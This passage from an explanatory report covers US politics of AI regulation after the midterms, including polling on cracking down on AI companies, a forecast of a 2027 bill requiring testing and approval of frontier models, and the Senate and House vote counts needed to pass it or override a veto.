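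An issue can influence lawmakers even if it decides few votes. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A member of Congress who votes for stricter rules therefore has the support of most voters and would lose few votes over it.

Hashim thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and expected Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that would be stronger than the proposed FRONTIER Act and would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Republican Jay Obernolte, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Voters backed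 restrictions on data centers where these were on the ballot, but hardly anyone got to vote directly on safety rules for AI models.

Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Hashim thought Trump might sign one after such a heavy defeat, but cautioned that nothing was certain. The day after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to pass a bill in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.
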